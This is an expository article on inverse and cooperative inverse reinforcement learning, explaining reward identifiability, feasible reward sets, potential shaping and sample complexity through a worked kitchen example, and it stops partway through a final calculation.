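# The limits of inferring human reward: identifiability and sample complexity in inverse and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

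## Inverse reinforcement learning and the two questions asked of it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function instead, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

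*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of the problem from several fields. Labour economists try to infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, health economists do the same with physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers with the flights of expert helicopter pilots. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Barnes and colleagues as the largest published application. Barnes and colleagues fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used the inferred preferences to improve the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

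Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, care about IRL because hand-written rewards easily go wrong. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Inferring the reward from people would avoid the need to write it by hand. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes this inference part of a game in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows.

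### A model of choice over time

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action), a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which is the weight on reward one step later. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from state s onward, and the Q-function is the value of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

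Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

Suppose that Maya cooks every evening and then either washes up or rests. There are two states, a clean kitchen and a dirty one, and the kitchen she finds tomorrow depends only on what she does tonight. An evening in a clean kitchen is worth 3 to her, an evening in a dirty one 0, and washing up costs her 2 in effort. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, the numbers are these:

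| Kitchen tonight | Action | Reward tonight | Kitchen tomorrow | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Wash up | 1 | Clean | 10 |
| Clean | Rest | 3 | Dirty | 9.3 |
| Dirty | Wash up | −2 | Clean | 7 |
| Dirty | Rest | 0 | Dirty | 6.3 |

Washing up is better than resting by 0.7 in both states. It lowers Maya's reward by 2 tonight and raises it by 3 tomorrow, which is worth 2.7 after discounting. If she were less patient, with γ below 2/3, she would rest every evening even with the same reward function.

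### Two models of the person

To infer reward from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) calls this assumption a behavioural model, and two such models dominate the theory.

A perfectly optimal human always takes an action with the highest Q. Under this model Maya washes up every evening, and a single evening of rest would refute it. Real records often contradict the model in this way, because different people act differently in the same observed situation, and so does the same person on different days.

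The soft-optimal human picks better actions more often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the probability of action a in state s as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and λ is the temperature, or noise level. (Some papers use its inverse, a "rationality" parameter that grows as choices improve.) As λ approaches 0 the person becomes a perfect maximiser, and as λ grows the choice approaches a uniform draw. Maya washes up on 99.9 percent of evenings at λ = 0.1, on 67 percent at λ = 1 and on 52 percent at λ = 10. Strictly, the Q in this formula allows for the person's own noise in the future: V(s) becomes λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ) instead of the highest Q. In the kitchen that raises all four values and leaves the gap between washing and resting at 0.7.

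Economists and computer scientists reached this formula with different accounts of the noise. Economists suppose that every evening each action carries an extra payoff that Maya sees and the observer does not (she may be tired, for example), and that she maximises the total. If these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail, the observer sees exactly the frequencies above. The IRL account replaces the hidden payoffs with a bonus of λ times the entropy, or unpredictability, of Maya's choice. Kang proves that if the two noise scales match, the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q, policy and distribution of observed behaviour in both accounts. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts from any record of states and actions, however long.

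The two accounts still imply different things about what Maya wants. Her evenings of rest are good decisions if she has hidden payoffs, but come from a taste for randomness if she gets an entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find it unclear why anyone would have such a taste. In an early Bayesian version of IRL, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treated departures from the best action as errors, and computed Q as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step on.

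### What unlimited data would settle, and how much data is enough

The inverse problem is to find r given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's behaviour. For a soft-optimal person, most of the theory also takes λ as known.

A learner sees only a record of states and actions, not the policy itself, so Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy from inferring the reward. Estimating the policy is ordinary statistics. Of the evenings that began with a dirty kitchen, the fraction on which Maya then washed up converges on the true probability as the record grows. The second problem is to infer the reward from an exactly known policy, and observing more evenings doesn't help with that.

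This raises two questions. The first, identifiability, is what unlimited data of a given kind would determine, either exactly or up to a stated change such as an added constant. The second, sample complexity, is how many observations a learner needs to come within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

Maya's neighbour Tom shows why the two questions need separate answers. Tom does not mind a dirty kitchen and mildly enjoys washing up, so his reward is 0.7 for washing and 0 for resting, whatever the state. His Q-values differ by 0.7, as Maya's do, so at any given temperature he washes up exactly as often as she does. At λ = 1, an observer needs about 340 evenings in each state to estimate the washing frequency to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. That sample complexity is manageable, but no number of evenings would show whether the person observed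 had Maya's reward or Tom's, because both rewards produce the same behaviour.

Sample complexity covers two kinds of data. Observations of the person show what she chooses, and observations of the environment show where actions lead. A record may contain plenty of one and little of the other. If Maya is perfectly optimal, she never rests, so an observer who only watches her can't learn what resting does to the kitchen. A soft-optimal Maya eventually tries every action, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, a long enough record reveals both the transition probabilities and her policy, provided every state can be reached from every other.

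Computation is a third difficulty, and more data does not remove it. Many IRL algorithms propose a reward, solve the whole MDP for the behaviour it implies, compare that with the observed behaviour, and repeat with another reward. Rawat and Rust note that policy iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP, takes a number of operations per step that grows with the cube of the number of states. With a thousand states, each step takes roughly a billion operations.

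### Four goals

How much of this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. In rising order of difficulty, a learner might try to:

1. imitate the person in the environment where the observations were made;
2. find one reward function that explains the observed behaviour;
3. find a reward function that gives the right behaviour in a new environment;
4. find the person's actual reward function.

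Imitation does not require knowing the reward. A learner can copy how often a person takes each action in each state, without assuming that the actions are good. Even methods that infer a reward can succeed without finding the right one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows this for an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features (for a driver, perhaps speed and distance from other cars). Two policies with the same expected discounted total of every feature earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so the algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's totals. That policy earns nearly as much of the expert's reward as the expert does, though the learner may never identify that reward.

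Once the policy is known, finding some reward that explains the behaviour is hardly any harder. Rawat and Rust show that, for a soft-optimal person at λ = 1, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always works. For Maya this gives −0.40 for washing up and −1.10 for resting. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but only restates it. It also equals Tom's reward minus a constant, even though Tom and Maya want different things.

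The difficulty arises when the environment changes. Suppose Maya and Tom each get a flatmate who washes up on half the evenings when they rest. Washing up still costs Maya 2 in effort, but it now raises her chance of a clean kitchen only from 50 to 100 percent, which is worth 1.35 after discounting, so she should rest. At λ = 1 her washing frequency falls from 67 to 34 percent, while Tom's stays at 67. A learner that had copied Maya's old habits would mispredict her new behaviour, and so would a learner that had explained those habits by Tom's reward.

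The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976. Forecasters at the time fitted models to people's past behaviour and assumed that people would behave the same way under a new government policy. Lucas objected that people's decision rules are responses to their circumstances, so when government policy changes, the rules change too and the fitted model stops applying. A forecast for changed circumstances needs something that stays fixed when circumstances change, and the natural candidate is the person's preferences. Cao and colleagues take from Lucas that the learner may need the specific reward the person faces, whereas any reward that fits the observed behaviour would be enough for imitation.

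Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so there is hardly any record of what Danes do when it is low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the market would look under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel leaves most citizens better off, increases revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody has tested these predictions in an experiment, but forecasts of this type have passed tests elsewhere. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of preferences to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

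In a machine learning demonstration, Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely with a standard imitation method, whose learned reward mixes the goal with the workings of the original body. It developed a new crawling gait with a method designed to separate the two. The second method's guarantee holds only for deterministic environments and for rewards that depend on the state alone, so it does not cover Maya's reward, which includes the effort of washing up.

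Recovering the actual reward is harder still. A reward function can predict a person's behavior correctly in every environment where anyone plans to use it and still be wrong about matters that don't arise in those environments. Economists have shown, according to Rawat and Rust, that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data, even when the data cannot identify the true one. Such predictions may be enough for a tax forecast, but judging whether a change makes a person better off usually requires more. A dishwasher, for example, would benefit Maya but leave Tom slightly worse off. Skalse likewise writes that finding the true preferences is not fundamentally important for imitation but is crucial for understanding what a person wants.

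### Origins

The question predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. Economists studied related problems in the 1970s, and in 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to choices made over time. This gave economics the field of dynamic discrete choice, and the same formula that IRL researchers now use for the soft-optimal human. In machine learning the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Cao and colleagues credit him with already recognising that it has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the first algorithms. They wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out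 what reward a natural system is optimising. Before presenting any algorithm, the paper characterises the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, now known as the feasible reward set.

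## Why the choices of a perfectly rational person fit many reward functions

If a person chooses perfectly, the action they take in each state must be worth at least as much in the long run as any other available action. Ng and Russell expressed this requirement as a set of inequalities that a reward function must satisfy to fit the person's choices.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose an observer knows how Maya's kitchen works, knows that γ = 0.9, and has seen that she washes up every evening, whether the kitchen is clean or dirty. The observer doesn't know the four rewards, which are w₁ for washing up in a clean kitchen, w₂ for washing up in a dirty one, and x₁ and x₂ for resting in a clean and a dirty kitchen respectively.

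The first step is to value the observed policy. Washing up every evening keeps the kitchen clean, so V(clean) = w₁ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₁ + … = 10w₁, and V(dirty) = w₂ + 9w₁. The second step is to value a single evening of rest, after which Maya goes back to washing up. This is worth x₁ + 0.9V(dirty) if the kitchen is clean tonight and x₂ + 0.9V(dirty) if it is dirty. Washing up is at least as good as resting in both states if

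- 1.9w₁ − 0.9w₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 (clean kitchen), and
- 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ − x₂ ≥ 0 (dirty kitchen).

The left-hand sides are what Maya loses by resting for one evening, and both equal 0.7 with her actual rewards. The observer only needs to check single evenings, because if no single departure from a policy improves on it, no series of departures does either.

Ng and Russell stated the condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

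(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the observed policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value function of the observed policy. Tonight's reward is the same whatever the person does, so it cancels. The inequality therefore compares only the expected value of tomorrow's state. In the kitchen example, it means that a clean evening is worth at least as much as a dirty one.

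With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, and nk unknowns if the reward can depend on the action. Each inequality is linear, so the rewards that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. This region is a polytope if the observer limits how large a reward can be. It is also convex, which means that any weighted average of two rewards in the region is in the region too. The reward halfway between Maya's and Tom's also makes washing up better than resting by 0.7.

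### Four changes that leave the choices alone

Washing up every evening is optimal under all of these reward functions:

| Reward function | Clean, wash up | Clean, rest | Dirty, wash up | Dirty, rest | Loss from one evening of rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya's | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maya's, doubled | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Maya's, after shaping | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
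| Maya's, with resting penalised | 1 | −100 | −2 | −100 | over 100 |

**Constant reward.** If every evening has the same reward whatever Maya does, every policy is optimal, including hers. Amin and Singh point out that observing the person in more environments doesn't rule this out, since a constant reward satisfies the inequalities in all of them. No algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent person either, because that person may happen to behave exactly as Maya does.

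The example depends heavily on the model of the person. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) objects that the example has given the wrong impression that rewards are never identifiable. A soft-optimal person with a constant reward would choose at random, so regular washing up would be evidence against a constant reward. Even for a perfectly optimal person, a modest assumption about ties would rule out a constant reward. If Maya sometimes took each of the actions tied for best, then her never resting would show that resting is strictly worse.

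**Positive rescaling.** Doubling all the rewards doubles every Q, and adding 5 to each reward raises every Q by 50. Neither change affects the order of the Qs. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They compare choosing between such rewards to choosing between dollars and cents. They remove this ambiguity by convention, setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Maya's four rewards, in the order of the table, then become 0.6, 1, 0 and 0.4.

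**Potential shaping.** Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at every step. The additions along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … have the discounted total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The terms after the first, Φ(s₀), cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the last leftover term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. The total therefore depends only on the present state, which Maya can no longer change. Every Q-value in that state falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

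Let Φ be 3 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one. Shaping then adds 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 for washing up in a clean kitchen, −3 for resting in a clean kitchen, 2.7 for washing up in a dirty kitchen, and 0 for resting in a dirty kitchen. Adding these to Maya's rewards gives 0.7 for washing up and 0 for resting in both states, which is Tom's reward function. The shaping moves the benefit of a clean kitchen from the evening when Maya enjoys it to the evening before, when she does the work.

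**Penalties on actions never taken.** Maya never rests, so only the two inequalities limit the rewards for resting. If her other rewards are fixed, x₁ can be anything up to 3.7 and x₂ anything up to 0.7, with no lower limit. Her choices would be the same whether she narrowly prefers washing up or would find an evening of rest unbearable. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) mentions that, for any observed policy, assigning 0 to the actions the person takes and −1 to all others produces a reward function that fits it.

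A person's choices fit even more reward functions when some states never occur. Suppose the kitchen starts clean and resting in a dirty kitchen is worth 0.75 to Maya instead of 0. She would still keep a clean kitchen clean (10 against 9.75), but she would leave a dirty one dirty (7.5 against 7). An observer who had only seen the clean kitchen could not rule this out. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define the feasible reward set for recorded data by requiring only that the observed policy earn the highest possible total from the person's starting state. Rewards in unvisited states still have limits, because Maya would let the clean kitchen go if a dirty one were worth more than about 7.8 to her in total.

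### One environment and all environments

Potential shaping comes from a practical problem in reinforcement learning. Programmers often add bonuses to a reward function so that a machine learns faster, but a badly chosen bonus changes what the machine learns to do. Toryn Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, moving forwards and then back gains 1 point overall, so with no discounting the bicycle does best by circling forever. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's learning program had driven a simulated bicycle in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point for this reason. A bonus based on a potential avoids the problem, because moving back loses the 3 points that moving forwards earned.

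Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other addition to the reward can make a worse policy optimal. Shaping and positive rescaling are therefore the changes that preserve the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

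This seems to conflict with the flatmate example, where Maya should start resting and Tom should not, even though Tom's reward is a shaped version of Maya's.

This happens because the shaping term depends on tomorrow's state. Before the flatmate arrived, resting always led to a dirty kitchen, and Tom's reward of 0 for resting was correct only for that case. If someone rests and the kitchen is clean the next day anyway, the shaped version of Maya's reward is 2.7, because the potential of tomorrow's state is 3, while Tom's reward is still 0. With the flatmate this happens half the time, so resting has an expected shaped reward of 1.35, against 0.7 for washing up, and a person with the shaped reward rests, as Maya does.

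Tom's reward and the fully shaped one therefore differ only on a transition that never happened in the original kitchen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study such changes in general. If rewards can depend on the next state, an observer can shift reward between an action's possible next states, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same, and can assign any reward to transitions that never occur. No behaviour in the original environment would reveal these changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change in a new environment, its expected reward there under the inferred function could be any number.

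A single environment also leaves the margins open. Potential shaping preserves Maya's loss of 0.7 from an evening of rest, and rescaling multiplies it by the same factor in both states. In a fixed environment the losses can change independently, provided that they stay positive. Skalse and colleagues give the exact rule. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if there is some function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

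expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Ψ is the value function of the new reward. Any choice of Ψ will do, which gives the same freedom as shaping, and the inequality allows each inferior action to be worse by any amount.

### The whole set in one formula

Ng and Russell's inequalities test a given reward function, but they don't directly show how to construct all those that pass. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, supplied an explicit description of the feasible reward set. Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to problems with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. In the notation of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement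 Learning*, a reward function is feasible if and only if it has the form

rₕ(s, a) = −Aₕ(s, a) · 1{the person never takes a in s at step h} + Vₕ(s) − expected Vₕ₊₁(next state),

for some A that is never negative and some V that is free except that it equals 0 after the last step.

The factor 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a penalty that applies only to actions the person never takes, and Aₕ(s, a) is the long-run loss from taking such an action once. The other two terms determine the reward of each action the person does take. If state s is worth Vₕ(s) in total, and the person can expect Vₕ₊₁ from the next state onwards, this step must contribute the difference.

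If Maya has only two evenings, she washes up on the first and rests on the second, since there is no third evening on which to enjoy a clean kitchen. Her true values are 4 for a clean kitchen and 1 for a dirty one on the first evening, and 3 and 0 on the second. In either state, resting on the first evening would lower her total reward by 1, and washing up on the second would lower it by 2. The formula then recovers her rewards. For washing up in a dirty kitchen on the first evening it gives 1 − 3 = −2, and for resting in a clean one, −1 + 4 − 0 = 3.

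An observer who doesn't know these values can substitute others. Setting every V and A to 0 gives the constant reward, and setting V to 0 and A to 1 gives the recipe of 0 and −1. Multiplying V and A by the same positive number rescales the reward. Subtracting a potential Φ from V while keeping A fixed is potential shaping.

The formula also shows that complete knowledge of Maya's optimal policy does not determine any of her rewards. The theorem allows the reward to differ from one evening to the next, so her two evenings involve eight unknown rewards (two states, two actions, two evenings). The formula replaces them with four values V, which can be any numbers, and four losses A, which can be any nonnegative numbers.

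How often the person takes each action makes no difference either, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli note. If a perfectly optimal Maya washed up on some dirty evenings and rested on others, an observer would conclude that the two actions have exactly the same Q, whether she rested on 1 percent of those evenings or 60 percent.

### Choosing one reward from the set

To act on an inferred reward, a machine usually needs a single reward function, or at least a weighting of the candidates. For two decades, most IRL algorithms included a rule for selecting one. Feasible-set methods instead return the whole set of candidates and leave the selection for later. The papers on these methods also give the number of samples needed to estimate the set.

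Maximum margin is the oldest rule. As Cao and colleagues describe it, Ng and Russell choose the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. In Maya's kitchen, that means making the two losses from resting as large as possible. (This example leaves out the full rule's penalty on large rewards.) If rewards must lie between −3 and 3, the sum of the two losses, 2.8w₁ − 0.8w₂ − x₁ − x₂, is greatest when washing up in a clean kitchen is worth 3 and everything else is worth −3. Resting in a clean kitchen is Maya's favourite evening, but the rule gives it the lowest reward allowed. Her behaviour is no evidence for that, because people often only slightly prefer what they choose to the alternatives.

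Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, finds the most random behaviour that matches certain totals in the record, such as the number of evenings spent washing up. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the resulting reward the "most non-committal" one consistent with the data. But the method can be non-committal about behaviour and still favour some rewards over others. Cao and colleagues argue that the usual formula tacitly assumes the person is myopic, as if every state were equally good to be in tomorrow.

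Under that assumption, the inferred reward of an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Maya, this gives Tom's reward again, apart from its scale and an added constant. The rule selects Tom's explanation over Maya's because it assumes that the person doesn't care about tomorrow's kitchen, which is Maya's only reason for washing up.

Both selections would fail when the flatmate moves in, since both imply that Maya will keep washing up. Amin and Singh illustrate more generally how a selection rule can pick one of the rewards that fit, only for a second environment to rule it out.

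A selected reward may still be useful. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a well-chosen reward can perform better than an arbitrary member of the feasible set, and that the best choice depends on the application. It may even lie outside the set, in which case it can't be the person's true reward. Good performance in one application is therefore weak evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

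The third approach is Bayesian. The observer starts with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any observation, and updates it on the person's choices. Suppose the prior gives 40 percent to Maya's reward, 10 percent to Tom's, and 50 percent to rewards under which an optimal person would rest. One evening of washing up eliminates the last group and leaves 80 percent for Maya's reward and 20 percent for Tom's. After a thousand more evenings the split is still 80 to 20, because an optimal person would always wash up under either reward. The prior alone determines this split, whereas in most statistical problems enough data eventually outweighs the prior.

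A prior can add evidence from outside the record. If a survey had found that four in five people who wash up every night do it because they dislike mess, 80 percent would be a reasonable probability for Maya's reward. Knowledge of people in general also counts heavily against a reward of −100 for an evening of rest, which watching Maya wash up could never exclude. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience adds no such evidence. This is true even of a uniform prior, since one that is uniform over the penalty for washing up is not uniform over the logarithm of that penalty. With any of these priors, the observer is left with probabilities for both Maya's reward and Tom's. Keeping both is more honest than selecting one, so some methods average over the remaining candidates.

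## What the choices of an imperfect chooser reveal, and what they leave open

A perfectly optimal Maya shows an observer only that washing up is best. A soft-optimal Maya sometimes rests, and the more resting costs her, the less often she does it. The frequencies of two actions therefore give the gap between their long-run values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log [π(a | s) ÷ π(b | s)]

If she washes up on 67 percent of evenings and λ = 1, the gap is log(0.67 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.7.

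Most of the alternative rewards that fit a perfectly optimal Maya fail this test. At λ = 1, a constant reward would make her wash up on 50 percent of evenings, and doubling her own reward would make her do so on 80 percent. With a penalty of 100 on resting, she would almost never rest. Only Tom's reward, the shaped version of hers, still gives 67 percent.

Moderate noise helps an observer most. At λ = 0.1 Maya rests about once in 1,100 evenings, and at λ = 10 she chooses almost at random, so in both cases the observer needs a long record to estimate the gap. With unlimited data, the observer can determine the gap for any known λ above 0.

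### One free number for every state

The gap in Q combines tonight's reward with the value of tomorrow's kitchen, and the frequencies don't show how much comes from each. A theorem by Cao and colleagues describes exactly what this leaves open. Take a policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

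makes π the soft-optimal policy, and v is the value function that goes with it. No other reward functions produce π.

The first half of the proof shows that every reward that fits has this form. For a soft-optimal person, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), so the choice formula becomes λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with f(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) and rearranging gives the formula above, with v = V.

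The other half shows that every reward of this form fits, whatever v is. Suppose that the person has reward f and values each future state at v. Then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and the formula for V(s) gives

λ log Σ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v is a consistent way to value the states. It remains to show that f has no other value function.

Let V be any value function of f, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting f into the formula for V gives

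exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ × expected g of the next state).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of terms that are at most exp(γ × max g). In the state where g is greatest, this gives max g ≤ γ × max g. Since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative. So g is 0 everywhere, V equals v, and the soft-optimal policy is π.

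Like the formula for the feasible reward set of a perfectly optimal person, this one contains a free value for each state. The older formula also allows a penalty of any size on each action the person never takes, but here the corresponding term is λ log π(a | s), which the record determines.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards. The record supplies only S × (A − 1) independent frequencies, because the frequencies in each state must add up to 1. That leaves S numbers free, one for each state. Maya's kitchen has four rewards and two independent frequencies, so two numbers are free. With 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 rewards and 4,000 independent frequencies, so 1,000 numbers are free.

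One of the S free numbers is harmless, because raising v by the same amount c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which never affects a choice. The other S − 1 can matter a great deal once the environment changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on reward identifiability from finite problems to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

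### Same behaviour, opposite predictions

Suppose that a person moves between two states. In each state they can stay, which keeps them there, or move, which takes them to the other state. The observer knows that γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and has seen that the person stays with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| v in states 1 and 2 | State 1, stay | State 1, move | State 2, stay | State 2, move |
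| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.78 | 8.39 | −0.69 | −9.69 |

With v = (0, 0), the rewards are just the logarithms of the probabilities. With v = (10, 0), moving out of state 1 earns 8.39 immediately but leads to a state worth 0. Staying earns only 0.78 but keeps the person in a state worth 10, which adds 9 after discounting, so staying is better by 9.78 − 8.39 = 1.39. Under the first reward function, staying is better by −0.22 + 1.61, which is also 1.39. In state 2 the two actions tie under both reward functions. The person therefore chooses with the same probabilities under both, and no amount of observing those choices can distinguish one reward function from the other.

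Now suppose that moving in state 1 leads back to state 1. Both actions then have the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the first reward function, the person would still move 20 percent of the time. Under the second, moving is better by 7.61, so the person would move over 99.9 percent of the time.

Intermediate predictions fit the record of past behaviour equally well. When v = (c, 0), moving in the changed environment is better than staying by 0.9c − 1.39. The predicted probability of moving is one half when c is 1.54, and varying c can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The record therefore does not constrain the prediction for this change.

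### The scale of the reward

So far the observer has known λ. Dividing the formula for f by λ shows what happens otherwise:

f(s, a)/λ = log π(a | s) + v(s)/λ − γ × (expected v of the next state)/λ

Since v is free, so is v/λ, and behaviour restricts only the ratio of reward to noise. Strong preferences with a lot of noise can therefore produce the same behaviour as weak preferences with little noise. If Maya's rewards were ten times as large and λ were 10 instead of 1, she would still wash up on 67 percent of evenings.

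This doesn't matter for some predictions. If the flatmate moves in and λ stays the same, both versions of Maya wash up on 34 percent of evenings. But it does matter when a reward of known size is added. Suppose rewards are amounts of money and someone pays Maya 1 for every evening she rests. At λ = 1, her gap of 0.7 in favour of washing up becomes 0.3 in favour of resting, and she rests on 57 percent of evenings. At λ = 10, the gap in favour of washing up falls only from 7 to 6, and she rests on 35 percent.

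Economists usually set the scale by convention. In a model of a choice between two options, they may set either one coefficient or the length of the whole coefficient vector to 1. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that the first convention can change whether a sequence of estimates converges. For example, if the chosen coefficient is close to zero, rescaling it to 1 makes all the others very large. The second convention avoids this problem.

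### The older result in econometrics

Econometricians knew about this ambiguity well before the IRL theorem. Rust stated in 1994 that models of dynamic discrete choice are in general not identified. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) then showed exactly what an observer must supply in addition to the choice frequencies and transition probabilities. The observer needs the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden payoffs, and the present and future value of one reference action. Exactly one reward function fits the data under a given set of these assumptions, but a different set yields a different reward function that fits the same data perfectly.

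The discount factor is on this list because a model of a person who ignores the future can reproduce the choices of any forward-looking person, as Charles Manski showed in 1993. Tom's reward explains Maya's frequencies equally well at γ = 0 and γ = 0.9.

The distribution of hidden payoffs affects more than the scale of the inferred rewards. If Maya rests once in 1,100 evenings, Gumbel noise with λ = 1 implies that resting is worse by 7, while normally distributed noise with the same variance implies 5.7. At a choice rate of 67 percent, the two estimates of the difference are much closer, at 0.7 and 0.8. Estimates for rarely chosen actions thus depend heavily on the assumed tail of the noise distribution, which an observer who sees only choices can hardly check.

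Magnac and Thesmar also show why reward is harder to infer from repeated choices than from one-off choices. When a choice has no future consequences, its frequency gives the difference in immediate reward between the options. When it does have future consequences, the frequencies no longer determine even this difference. On the night itself, washing up gives Maya 2 less reward than resting but gives Tom 0.7 more, so the frequencies don't show whether the person likes washing up.

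Some comparisons can be made without knowing the reference action's value. Magnac and Thesmar prove that the data determine the difference in value between two plans: take some action now and the reference action next time, or take the reference action both times. In both plans the person chooses freely afterwards. Suppose that resting is the reference action and the kitchen starts clean. For Maya, washing up and then resting earns 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and resting twice earns 3. For Tom the totals are 0.7 and 0. The difference is 0.7 for both. Both plans leave the kitchen dirty on the third evening, so the unknown value of a dirty kitchen cancels.

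### Fixing one action's reward

The usual repair is to choose one action in each state, the anchor action, and set its reward to a known number, typically 0. This supplies the S missing numbers. Kang gives the calculation in steps, which are short enough to follow in Maya's kitchen with λ = 1 and resting as the anchor:

1. For the anchor action, the formula for f becomes V(s) = γ × (expected V after resting) − log π(rest | s). Resting always leads to a dirty kitchen, and −log 0.33 is about 1.1. So V(dirty) = 0.9 × V(dirty) + 1.1, which gives 11. V(clean) is also 11.
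2. The reward for washing up is log π(wash | s) + V(s) − 0.9 × V(clean), or −0.4 + 11 − 9.9 = 0.7, in both states.
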